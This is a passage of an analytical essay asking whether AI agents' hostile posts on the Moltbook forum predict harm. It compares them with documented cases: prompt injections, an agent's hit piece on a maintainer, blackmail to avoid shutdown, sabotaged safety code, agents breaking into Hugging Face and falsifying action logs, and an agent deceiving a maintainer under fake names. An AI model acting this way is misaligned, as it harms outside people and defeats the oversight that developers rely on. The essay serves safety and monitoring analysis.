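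For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, only the developer or an outside evaluator with access from the developer could run these tests, and the agent's owner may have to supply the framework's logs. For an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen, any skilled researcher with enough computing power could run them once the owner had shared the logs. OpenAI was in a better position in July 2026 because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were its own and were running in its evaluation.

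With these records, an evaluator should first replay the hostile post, then run the model under a neutral prompt and compare the activations. If the villain features disappear, they probably came from the prompt. If they remain, the evaluator should compare the model with an earlier version and steer against the features to see whether the hostility stops. No study has shown how often this procedure would wrongly clear a misaligned model, so a result that clears the model should lower the estimated probability of misalignment only a little.

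## Checking what the agents had the tools to do

Regardless of a model's test results, an evaluator also needs to find out what the agent behind a hostile post was able to do, because that determines how much harm could follow.

Suppose a chatbot without tools writes "Humans must be deleted" to a user. Nothing more happens unless the user acts on the message. Now suppose the same model writes it as an agent with a shell (a program for running commands on a computer), an email account, stored passwords and access to money. The sentence may be equally weak evidence of misalignment in both cases, but the possible losses are much larger with the agent. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent will empty a wallet holding $50,000 is an expected loss of $50. A chatbot that can't reach the wallet puts none of that money at risk, however hostile it is.

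### An inventory of means

An evaluator needs to know an agent's permissions (what the software lets it read, change, send or buy), its credentials (the passwords and keys that let it act in its owner's name on other systems), and its persistence (its ability to carry on after a conversation ends). The evaluator also needs to know whether the agent can recruit other agents, which of its actions need a human's approval, and how fast its owner could stop it.

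OpenClaw had wide permissions when Moltbook opened. The security vendor Palo Alto Networks wrote in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) that it could browse the web, read and write files, send emails, shop and schedule calendar entries. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), the project's documentation from late February, calls it "an AI gateway with shell access". Running commands in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer, was optional. By May, OpenClaw's security page stated that the agent could by default run commands on its owner's computer without asking for approval. The developers call this an intentional choice for an assistant with one trusted owner.

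TechSpot reported that OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August, improved on several of these points. The table compares a typical installation from early 2026 with later versions, though owners could change most of the settings.

| Item | What to find out | Typical OpenClaw agent in early 2026 | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What can it read, change, send or buy? | Files, web, email and calendar; commands on the owner's computer | File access can be limited to one workspace; the sandbox is still off by default |
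| Credentials | Which accounts can it use? | Keys and log-ins in files on the same computer, plus any account the owner connected | Secrets that the agent requests stay out of the chat and the model's input |
| Persistence | Can it act without a new prompt? | A timer every 30 minutes, memory files and an editable character file | Scheduled jobs; one-time approvals expire if a job starts to behave differently |
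| Recruitment | Can it reach other agents? | Moltbook posts, comments and private messages | Messages to other conversations and services, unless the owner restricts them |
| Human approval | Which actions must wait for a person? | Usually none for commands | Owners who require approval can give it from a phone |
| Stopping time | How soon would the owner notice a problem? | Seconds to switch off, but perhaps hours to notice | Much the same, though phone alerts may help |

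Some of these items matter more in combination. The 30-minute timer gives an agent about 16 turns while its owner sleeps for eight hours. If no command needs approval, the owner may not learn of a problem until the agent has caused it.

Even when approval steps exist, they can fail. In a later post on its security plans, OpenClaw admitted that prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, so users turn them off after a few minutes. The developers are experimenting with prompts that appear only when a command doesn't fit the task. They also warn that their new file protections are not a sandbox, because an add-on that can run any shell command can still get around them. Version 2.0 therefore improves security, but only to a limited extent, for an owner who leaves the sandbox off.

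The assumption of one trusted owner suits a public forum poorly, though it works for a private assistant. An owner could stop strangers from messaging an agent and still send it to Moltbook every few hours to read strangers' posts. The developers usually close a report of hidden instructions without action unless the instructions also get past a barrier such as a log-in or a sandbox, presumably because they think the agent is only using permissions its owner granted. That is a fair definition of a software bug, but it won't help an owner whose agent has obeyed a stranger.

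### Unsafe skills and hidden instructions

Anyone could publish a skill for OpenClaw agents on ClawHub, the project's directory of add-ons. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found 14 fake skills there within days. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools but infected computers, and one reached the directory's front page. ClawHub now scans add-ons, and OpenClaw blocks installation of any release that ClawHub has marked as malicious and quarantined. Owners can still install add-ons from other sources.

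Attackers could also reach agents through posts on the forum. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads, and the agent treats them as orders. Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, counted 506 attempts among 19,802 posts from Moltbook's first days (about 2.6%). Their *RISK ASSESSMENT REPORT Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) also attributes 86% of the manipulative content to a single actor.

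At that rate, exposure is likely. If the attempts were spread evenly, an agent that read 15 posts per visit would have a 33% chance of seeing at least one attempt on a single visit and about a 91% chance over six visits.

But the 2.6% depends heavily on who was posting that week and on what researchers count. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs found that the two accounts behind the "No more humans" flood made 1,884 posts with hidden instructions. If Riegler and Gautam's count included none of these, adding them would raise the rate to about 11%. Zhang and colleagues, who used a narrower definition and a longer period, found that prompt injections made up 3.7% of 15,915 attacks, or about 0.1% of all posts and comments.

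Zhang and colleagues found that 4.9% of replies to attack posts were compliant and 7.5% were defensive, while 17% treated the post as a topic for philosophical discussion. These figures don't show how often the attacks succeeded, because an agent can agree in a comment and then do nothing, or obey without commenting. 10a Labs sorted the malicious posts into 74 classes, including attempts to steal credentials and to run commands on owners' computers, but did not measure whether any agent complied.

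### Zenity's harmless campaign

In *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, the security company Zenity tested whether agents would act on what they read. Its researchers published posts encouraging agents to visit a harmless web page that recorded where each visit came from. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. Other agents also published their own variations of the posts, so the message spread beyond the accounts Zenity controlled.

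In laboratory trials, agents running on GPT-5.2 and Claude models largely ignored simple injections and skipped or even downvoted posts that looked like spam. The researchers rewrote their posts until the test agents responded, and used several accounts to publish and upvote the posts.

Zenity's campaign is good evidence that a stranger could get many agents to take a small action outside the forum, but weaker evidence that they would have done something harmful. Assistants that browse the web normally follow links, and a well-aligned model might follow one but refuse to hand over a password. Calling the result a "botnet" is an exaggeration, because a botnet is a network of computers under an attacker's control, and Zenity only got agents to visit a page.

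The number of agents is also uncertain. An agent whose internet address changes would be counted twice, and several agents on one network might be counted as one. Zenity gives the total as over 1,000 in one passage and "hundreds" in another. Even a few hundred would be serious if the page had been harmful and the agents had obeyed it.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him as saying that the project requires the involvement of a human who understands any new code. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, and linked to it from the discussion of its code.

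The agent did this harm with a website, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, and freedom to post without approval. It needed no stolen password or hidden instruction. The Decoder reported that about a quarter of commenters believed the agent's version of events. The agent later apologised, but the attack stayed online.

The agent's owner came forward anonymously a few days later. In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the owner calling the project a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs, manage its own reminders and blog about its work. When it reported comments on its code, the owner usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the criticism it was receiving, the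 owner told it to "act more professional", then left it running for six days after the attack.

The owner also published the agent's character file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone. The owner did not know when the line about standing down had appeared. The agent was allowed to edit the file and had spent some time on Moltbook early on, so it may have written the line itself.

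Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without an order at 75%, that its owner directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human posed as an agent at 5%. Part of his evidence is The Shamblog's record of the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. This makes it unlikely that a person was doing everything by hand, but an owner could have ordered the attack with one short message. Outsiders don't have the agent's full logs and can't verify the owner's statement. His ranking of the possibilities seems right, though the exact percentages are guesses.

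He calls the attack a case of misaligned AI behaviour. Most developers would reject such behaviour, but it is weak evidence about any particular model. The owner switched among models from several companies, and it is not publicly known which one wrote the post. The character file also encouraged the agent to be combative.

The owner had taken one sensible precaution by running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the owner's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh. Someone who listed only what the agent could do to its owner would have rated MJ Rathbun as fairly safe.

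Other owners had milder surprises. Jack Luo, a computer science student, said that his OpenClaw agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches without his explicit direction. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* mentions earlier reports of agents that deleted far more data than they were told to. Neither case required a hostile model, and reading manifestos would not have warned the owners.

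### Friendly agents that take orders from strangers

Tools make hostile agents more dangerous, as well as friendly agents that obey the wrong person. Gautam described Moltbook's agents as "very naïve" because they do what they are told. Krebs on Security (2026) wrote that agents with access to a user's files and services blur the line between a trusted co-worker and an insider threat. An agent eager to help may share a password if another agent politely asks for it.

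Friendly agents may be the larger danger because there are more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 agents have the same tools and five of them write hostile posts. If 10% of the hostile agents do something harmful, the expected number is 0.5. If 2% of the other 995 obey a harmful instruction from a stranger, the expected number is about 20. So Moltbook's ratio of 21 pro-human posts to each anti-human one is little reason for an owner to feel safe.

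The security researchers worried mainly about security flaws and what agents could access, rather than the extinction and secret languages in the headlines. Willison told Fortune that prompt injection was the most obvious risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus worried most about agents with full access to their users' passwords and databases. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel warned Marcus about giving insecure software "unfettered access". Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* mostly found spam, scams and security risks on the forum. 10a Labs wrote that the risk is that agents "are designed to be trusting".

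The agents' discussions were closer to the researchers' concerns than to the headlines. Of the heavily discussed posts that 10a Labs grouped by topic, 113 were about malicious skills and whether to trust other people's code, and 20 were about human extinction.

The contrast is not perfect, because Riegler and Gautam did include anti-human manifestos among their critical risks. They cited hundreds of thousands of upvotes, but votes on Moltbook were easy to inflate. Their ranking also mostly covered what could go wrong in February, with the models of that time and known software weaknesses. It may not hold for later agents, because a more capable model that really was hostile could misuse the same permissions without a stranger's instructions.

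Owners can remove an agent's access to a wallet without first settling whether the model is hostile. This protects the money from a hostile model and from a friendly one misled by a post it read. But people install these agents for what they can do. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes them more fun and interesting, "but also the more dangerous".

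## Comparing what agents say with what they do

Removing an agent's access limits the harm it can do, but most owners leave some in place and would like a warning before an agent misuses it. Hostile talk can serve as that warning only if it tends to come before harmful acts. In two experiments from 2025 and two incidents from July 2026, researchers could read what agents wrote, often including their private reasoning, and compare it with what the agents did.

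### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of models acting harmfully to protect themselves or pursue their own interests, which it called agentic misalignment. The Decoder reported that Anthropic ran 16 models from several developers as email agents in simulated companies. The agents had access to sensitive data and could send messages without human oversight. In one scenario, the agent learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair.

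Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. According to The Jerusalem Post, models often went ahead even when instructed not to cause harm.

The models' reasoning was cold but not contemptuous. gentic.news quoted Grok 3 Beta calling blackmail "risky and unethical" and then choosing it as possibly the most effective option. Willison quoted a model in another scenario that decided to cancel an emergency call so that nobody would rescue a man named Kyle, calling this "a clear strategic necessity". The blackmail email counts as hostile talk because it was a threat, but it was also the harmful act itself, so it came too late to be a warning.

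Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, that the scenario was real. Anthropic had given it an instruction designed to show whether suspecting a test changed its behaviour. gentic.news reported blackmail rates of 55.1% when the model believed the situation was real and 6.5% when it believed it was a test. Both are well below the 96% in the original scenario, so they shouldn't be compared directly with that result.

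A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer in tests than it is. Claude blackmailed 55% of the time when it thought the stakes were real, but if it had taken half of the runs for tests, its average rate would have been about 31%. Claude itself sorted the runs into real and test, however, so the difference may not come from the belief alone. A detail that made the story seem staged might also have made blackmail less attractive.

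The main criticism of the study, which Anthropic acknowledged, is that its scenarios left the models little choice. Dataconomy (2025) quoted the researchers as saying that they forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer more options. The researchers also compared their prompts to Chekhov's gun, because the prompts put the affair and the shutdown next to each other. The 96% rate comes from a story that was almost bound to suggest blackmail, so it can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. The study is better evidence that a model can recognise an act as wrong, say so in its reasoning, and do it anyway.

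### A model that behaved well in chat

In a second Anthropic study, from November 2025, researchers gave a model information about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without properly doing the task. They then trained it on real coding environments that Anthropic had used to develop Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model became worse on all of Anthropic's misalignment tests when it learned to cheat, although no one had trained it to misbehave in the other ways those tests measured. The pattern resembles the emergent misalignment seen in models trained on insecure code.

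Evoke Security (2025) reported that the model hid its intentions from the user in 50% of responses. The model also sabotaged code 12% of the time in ways that would make its cheating harder to detect. The Decoder reported that when the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. In one example, the model used its private reasoning to prepare a false, harmless-sounding goal to give the user.

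Anthropic then tried to correct the model with further training based on human ratings, a standard method. Afterwards the model seemed aligned in chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks. An evaluator who had only talked to it would have wrongly concluded that it was aligned. The corrective training may have consisted mostly of conversations, so the model learned to behave well in them, but this is a guess.

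This result is another reason to distrust friendly forum posts as evidence of how an agent behaves when it works, because posting on a forum is more like chatting than like programming. But the researchers had told the model how to cheat and trained it in settings that rewarded cheating. Their experiment shows that a model's words and conduct can differ in this way, but it doesn't measure how often they do in ordinary models.

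### The message board and the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a much larger case and was not an experiment. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

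OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages. In the first message on what became the main board, posted on 8 July, an agent asked for ideas about such a task.

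About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, breaking into its systems and copying private data. Roughly 95% of these attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model" and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had switched off the model's filters against hacking for the test.

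Most of the messages were about cheating on the test. METR sorted about 70,000 entries from the week of the attack, excluding files and entries it couldn't classify. Around 53% shared information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, 10% reported results, 5% coordinated work and 4% were automated logs. These shares are approximate because METR elsewhere counts about 63,000 non-file messages.

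The agents sounded like staff in an excited and rather disorganised workplace. When one agent found the board, it wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Agents thanked one another, apologised for false alarms, appointed owners for shared jobs and vetoed each other's plans. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of work assignments.

### Why the agents joined

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have had perfect scores without attacking anyone.

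The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the imagined scorer worked. METR used AI agents to label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
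| Gaining shared infrastructure or log-ins | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| Doing a job another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and helping peers seems to have mattered more than its last place in the table suggests. Many agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that risked ending their own runs so that others could learn from them. One agent gave up a very large remaining budget after others pressed it to, reasoning that its own prospects were already near zero: "Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher suggested that agents may have taken orders from one another because they had been trained to collaborate in some situations.

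The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness. In a sample of 10–30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised the behaviour as unintended, and found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of the task. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

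Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

This is misaligned conduct in the ordinary sense, because the agents pursued a passing score by means that OpenAI had ruled out. It is less clear that they were scheming, since they worked hard to deceive a scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

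### Whether the agents expressed hostility

In its section on the agents' reasoning, METR describes reasons that concern the scorer, the tasks and other agents. The section doesn't report any contempt for humans, threats against them or demands for freedom from human control.

METR ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, but none looked for hostile or autonomy-seeking talk. The absence of such talk from the report is therefore weaker evidence that it was rare than a search that found nothing would be. Two less systematic searches could have found some. One examined 10–30 transcripts for motives beyond completing the task. The other was an open-ended search for interesting behaviour, and it found conflicts between agents. A manifesto against humanity would probably have stood out in either, so hostile talk was probably rare, though nobody has measured it.

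Some of the agents' language could count as autonomy talk under a broad definition. When a coordinator expected one agent to sacrifice its run, the agent decided that "We should obey collective", which put other agents' wishes ahead of the user's. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, which is a form of escaping observation. In the examples METR saw, however, they were trying to get past whatever blocked their next step, rather than claiming a right to be left alone, as some of Moltbook's agents did.

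The agents' reasoning was in one respect more reliable than the record of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. All the cases METR found were small tests, which the agents openly described as successful in their reasoning. METR found no evidence that agents manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. An evaluator who compares what agents say with what they do therefore needs a record of actions that the agents can't edit.

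### Limits of the investigation

The investigators could not question the main model or run it under other conditions, such as different prompts or no message board, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the attack. The incident is therefore better evidence of what this model did in one test than of a disposition that would persist elsewhere. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the investigation cannot show whether the attack is connected to Anthropic's finding that learning to cheat leads to wider misconduct.

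The researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of the transcripts because many ran to millions of tokens. Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. It often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR didn't notice Sol lying but could not rule it out. If Sol was too charitable, it might also have passed over hostile remarks, which is another reason not to conclude that there were none.

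OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could publish. It allowed them to quote only thirty snippets of the agents' original reasoning, so the report paraphrases other snippets. METR disclosed that its researchers worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. The researchers stood by their conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

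Some readers objected that OpenAI had limited the investigation to too short a period. It covered 26 June to 13 July, but OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned boards in training since May. These readers argued that METR should have insisted on seeing how the coordination began, or else withdrawn.

The critics are right that the missing weeks matter, since those weeks might show whether training had rewarded this kind of cooperation. But they overstate what was missing. OpenAI had wiped the earlier messages on 6 July, and two days later an agent founded the main board without knowing about any other board. METR had that agent's reasoning from before its first message. Withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account.

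### Fake identities in a British test

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, a similar incident occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

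By these figures, Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%). But the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent persistently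 behaving in a potentially deceptive way against a real person without being instructed to.

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agent's persistence at its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe they couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond it, as with the impossible tasks at OpenAI. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking.

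It is less clear what the agents knew was forbidden. AISI says it had not specifically told them to avoid social engineering or stay off the open internet. But eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reported that, according to OpenAI, Sol's two actions used the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited. The prompts may have differed between runs. AISI also doesn't know when the agents realized their targets were real. If they thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, the deception is weaker evidence about how they would treat people elsewhere.

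The incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' powerful models, although Out-Law noted that some commentators suspected this. AISI doesn't sell these models, and the incident exposed its own mistakes, including a lack of monitoring during the runs. Its security team discovered the activity because data was leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff read what the agent had been writing only after that discovery.

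### What a monitor for hostile words would have caught

The last column below is an inference about what these developers or testers would have found if they had run a monitor that searched agents' messages and reasoning for contempt, threats and calls for action against humans. None of the investigators reported testing such a monitor.

| Case | What the agents wrote | What they did | What the monitor would probably have caught |
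|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated companies | Calculations about risks and benefits, then a threat | Blackmailed a manager | The threat, as the agent made it |
| Model that learned to cheat | Acceptable answers in chat | Sabotaged safety code | Nothing in the chats |
| Hugging Face | Requests, results and plans for cheating | Broke into a company's systems | Little or nothing before the attack |
| AISI's exercise | Persuasive messages under false names | Tried to plant malicious code | Little, unless the messages became threatening |

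On Moltbook, by contrast, a monitor would have flagged hundreds of anti-human posts, but no attack is known to have followed from them. These cases are too few and too unusual to show how often hostile talk and harmful conduct occur together, but they count against using hostile words as the main warning of harm. They don't show that hostile talk is harmless, since an agent that did hate humans might say so before acting.

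Searching for violent words would not have helped much with the Hugging Face agents. OpenAI had asked them to hack software, so words such as "attack" and "exploit" would have appeared even in the transcripts of agents that followed the rules. The agents also called one another "poisoned", but only meant that an agent had already seen its flag illegitimately.

A monitor that searched for admissions of rule-breaking would probably have done much better. The agents wrote plainly in their reasoning that they were cheating, that Hugging Face was outside their task, and that they would go on anyway. METR's search for involvement in the attack identified about 700 agents, but METR ran it weeks later, when it knew what to look for. A monitor running during the test would have had to separate these statements from the ordinary talk of agents doing a hacking exercise, and its false-alarm rate is unknown.

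Human readers could not have replaced the monitor. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, a guess at the low end of "tens of thousands", the 700 attackers would have been 3.5% of them. Someone choosing transcripts at random would have needed to read about 65 for a 90% chance of finding at least one attacker, and many of the attackers' transcripts were millions of tokens long.

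## How experts, developers and evaluators treated the talk

Anyone who builds a monitor for AI agents has to decide which of the agents' statements matter. When Moltbook opened, prominent people in AI disagreed about whether anything the agents said there mattered, and some changed their minds within days.

### A sign of things to come

At the end of January, Elon Musk said that Moltbook represented "the very early stages of the singularity", a supposed point after which machines improve too fast for humans to follow. Andrej Karpathy had praised the site on 30 January, singling out the agents' discussions of how to speak privately. Platformer probably overstates the case when it says the screenshots he quoted turned out to be fake, because Eudaemon_0 publicly told Karpathy that it had written the post about encrypted messages. It also said that its owner could read everything it wrote and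 that the encryption was meant to keep out third parties. If so, the post was hardly autonomy talk. It also advertised the owner's app.

Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, called Moltbook a "wright brothers demo" in issue 443 of his personal newsletter, *Import AI*, because it connected tens of thousands of agents, while earlier demonstrations had connected tens or hundreds. He mentioned posts about treating Claude as a god, switching from one model to another, security holes and crypto scams, but no hostile posts.

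Clark was more interested in what agents might do with such a forum. They might trade in their own currency or pay humans to do tasks. They might use old posts to influence new agents that arrived with no history, or to coordinate on a large scale. Someone might turn the site's best discussions into a training environment for future models. If open-weight models became good enough to run these agents, developers could no longer control them by cutting off access.

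The question about coordination proved relevant five months later, when OpenAI's agents used a message board in roughly this way, although they set it up themselves and mostly discussed how to cheat on a test.

Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of claims about AI, responded to Clark by name. It argued that people like him were reading emergence into the text, and compared this to earlier research in which models seemed to gain new abilities because of how researchers measured them. The criticism applies to Clark's statement that agents rather than people drove the conversation, a claim that later work on who wrote the posts makes doubtful. It is weaker against his questions about the future, which don't depend on whether the posts meant anything.

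### Fiction replayed

On 30 January, Simon Willison called Moltbook the most interesting place on the internet. Three days later, The New York Times quoted him as saying, "Most of it is complete slop." In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, which reproduces his part of the article, Willison said that one bot would wonder whether it was conscious, others would reply, and together they would play out science fiction from their training data.

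Willison's view had mostly not changed. He had been interested in what the agents could do, such as controlling a phone, and he still told the Times that agents had become much more powerful in a few months. When the reporter asked him to check a line saying the bots' talk had "intrigued" him, he suggested "entertained" instead, because he had seen bots behave like this before.

On 6 February, Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review called the phenomenon "AI theater". Slashdot's *Moltbook, Reddit, and The Great AI-Bot Uprising That Wasn't* reports that other critics argued bots can only mimic conversations they have seen elsewhere, including forum discussions of AI turning on humanity. It also quotes Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian, who said he was "excited and alarmed but most excited".

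The critics were probably right about where the words came from, but the experiments on training text suggest that what this text says about AI can also affect how models behave. Willison also thought the fiction could do harm, and warned that people and other bots could use plain English to coax these agents into malicious behaviour.

### Security first

Karpathy at least partly changed his mind. Within days he called Moltbook "a dumpster fire" and warned people not to run the software on their own computers. He conceded that he might have overhyped what people could see on the site, but said he was not overhyping large networks of autonomous agents in principle. He didn't know whether a coordinated "skynet" would follow, but he expected a security nightmare and thought there might also be text viruses that spread from agent to agent, better jailbreaks and botnet-like activity. Moltbook's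 open database had exposed his own agent, among others.

Gary Marcus was alarmed from the start, but about security and privacy rather than a revolt. In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, he wrote, "Not everything that is interesting is a good idea." Fortune quoted him as calling OpenClaw "basically a weaponized aerosol". In a later version of the essay, he told readers who cared about security or privacy not to use OpenClaw, or a friend's computer that had it installed, since any password they typed there might be vulnerable. Marcus doubts that language models will ever provide the basis for the kind of AI agents we need, but his argument doesn't require the agents to be clever or hostile.

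Platformer summarised Willison's "lethal trifecta", three conditions that together put an agent at risk: it can read private data, it is exposed to text from strangers, and it can send information out. Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab* stressed a fourth condition, memory that lasts from one session to the next. An attacker can split an instruction across several harmless-looking messages, which the agent may save and later reassemble. If that is the main danger, people who searched Moltbook for manifestos would have missed the posts that mattered most.

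Willison thought the most promising remedy was CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, but it was already ten months old and he had not yet seen a convincing implementation. He expected people to take bigger and bigger risks "until something terrible happens".

### Concern that did not depend on authorship

Zvi Mowshowitz thought that most of what happened on Moltbook was real, but that the more viral a post was, the more likely someone had faked or engineered it. This didn't reassure him much, because even the faked posts usually resembled things models had done elsewhere. He was glad the experiment was taking place in public, mostly in English, while the agents could do little damage.

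This is a good argument for continuing an inquiry after a post turns out to be staged. But if a faked post is worrying because models have behaved that way in other settings, the evidence comes from those settings, and Moltbook added little to what researchers knew about the models. Mowshowitz more or less accepted this. No particular event on the site had surprised him, and he valued it largely as a demonstration that would make other people pay attention.

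Even people who were worried disagreed about one story. A Moltbook agent called u/sam_altman told others to save water by writing less, while filling the site with its own comments. Its owner said he had given it the goal "save the environment", it had locked him out of his accounts, and a friend had unplugged the computer. The agent supposedly justified the lockout in a post with the line "Planetary survival > Admin privileges." Kat Woods, who publicised the story, thought it looked real and said it showed why AI development should pause. Mowshowitz guessed it was a joke that had got out of hand. Scott Alexander called it performance art, because no other OpenClaw agent had shown nearly as much competence and hardly anyone would give an agent such a goal.

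Alexander's doubts seem justified. The agent's spam was certainly on the site, but only the lockout would be strong evidence of misalignment, and we have only the owner's word for it and a post that he could have ordered.

On 30 January, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the agents' writing was "the work of a bizarre and beautiful new lifeform". After looking further over the weekend, he suggested that the swarm was about 95% fake. He expected the fake share to fall, because most of the agents' projects seemed to fail when the agents didn't keep working on them, and the length of task that models could complete was doubling about every five months.

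A few agents had called a strike for 1 March, and one had proposed that strikers switch to open-source models for 24 hours. Alexander said that even a small strike would move him towards treating Moltbook as real. This was a sensible test because it depended on what the agents did rather than on how many endorsed the idea.

Alexander hoped that AI companies would not step in, because he preferred to see agents behave strangely while they were still easy to shut down. Some of his readers were more worried. One, whom he knew as a sceptic about AI safety, wrote that if the agents were getting close to consciousness, people should kill them now. Alexander was surprised that cute and relatable behaviour had frightened someone who was unmoved by the usual arguments. Talk can evidently alarm people by making agents seem human, which has little to do with how likely the agents are to do harm.

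### What the companies did

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 3 February that Moltbook might be a passing fad but that OpenClaw was not. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI announced on 17 February that it was hiring OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, and Altman said Steinberger would lead work on the company's next generation of personal agents.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said in an Instagram question-and-answer session that he did not find Moltbook "particularly interesting", though he was amused by the humans who posed as bots there. Meta went on to buy the site in March, and a spokesperson said the team would open up new ways for agents to work for people and businesses.

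Both companies evidently saw commercial value in agents that act and communicate. Neither deal shows that the buyer had examined the hostile posts and found them harmless. Tech Policy Press drew a lesson for governance from Moltbook, that harm can come from the way a system lets agents interact even if no single model seems to break a rule. If that is right, Meta took on some responsibility for the agents' behaviour when it bought the forum, no matter who had built their models.

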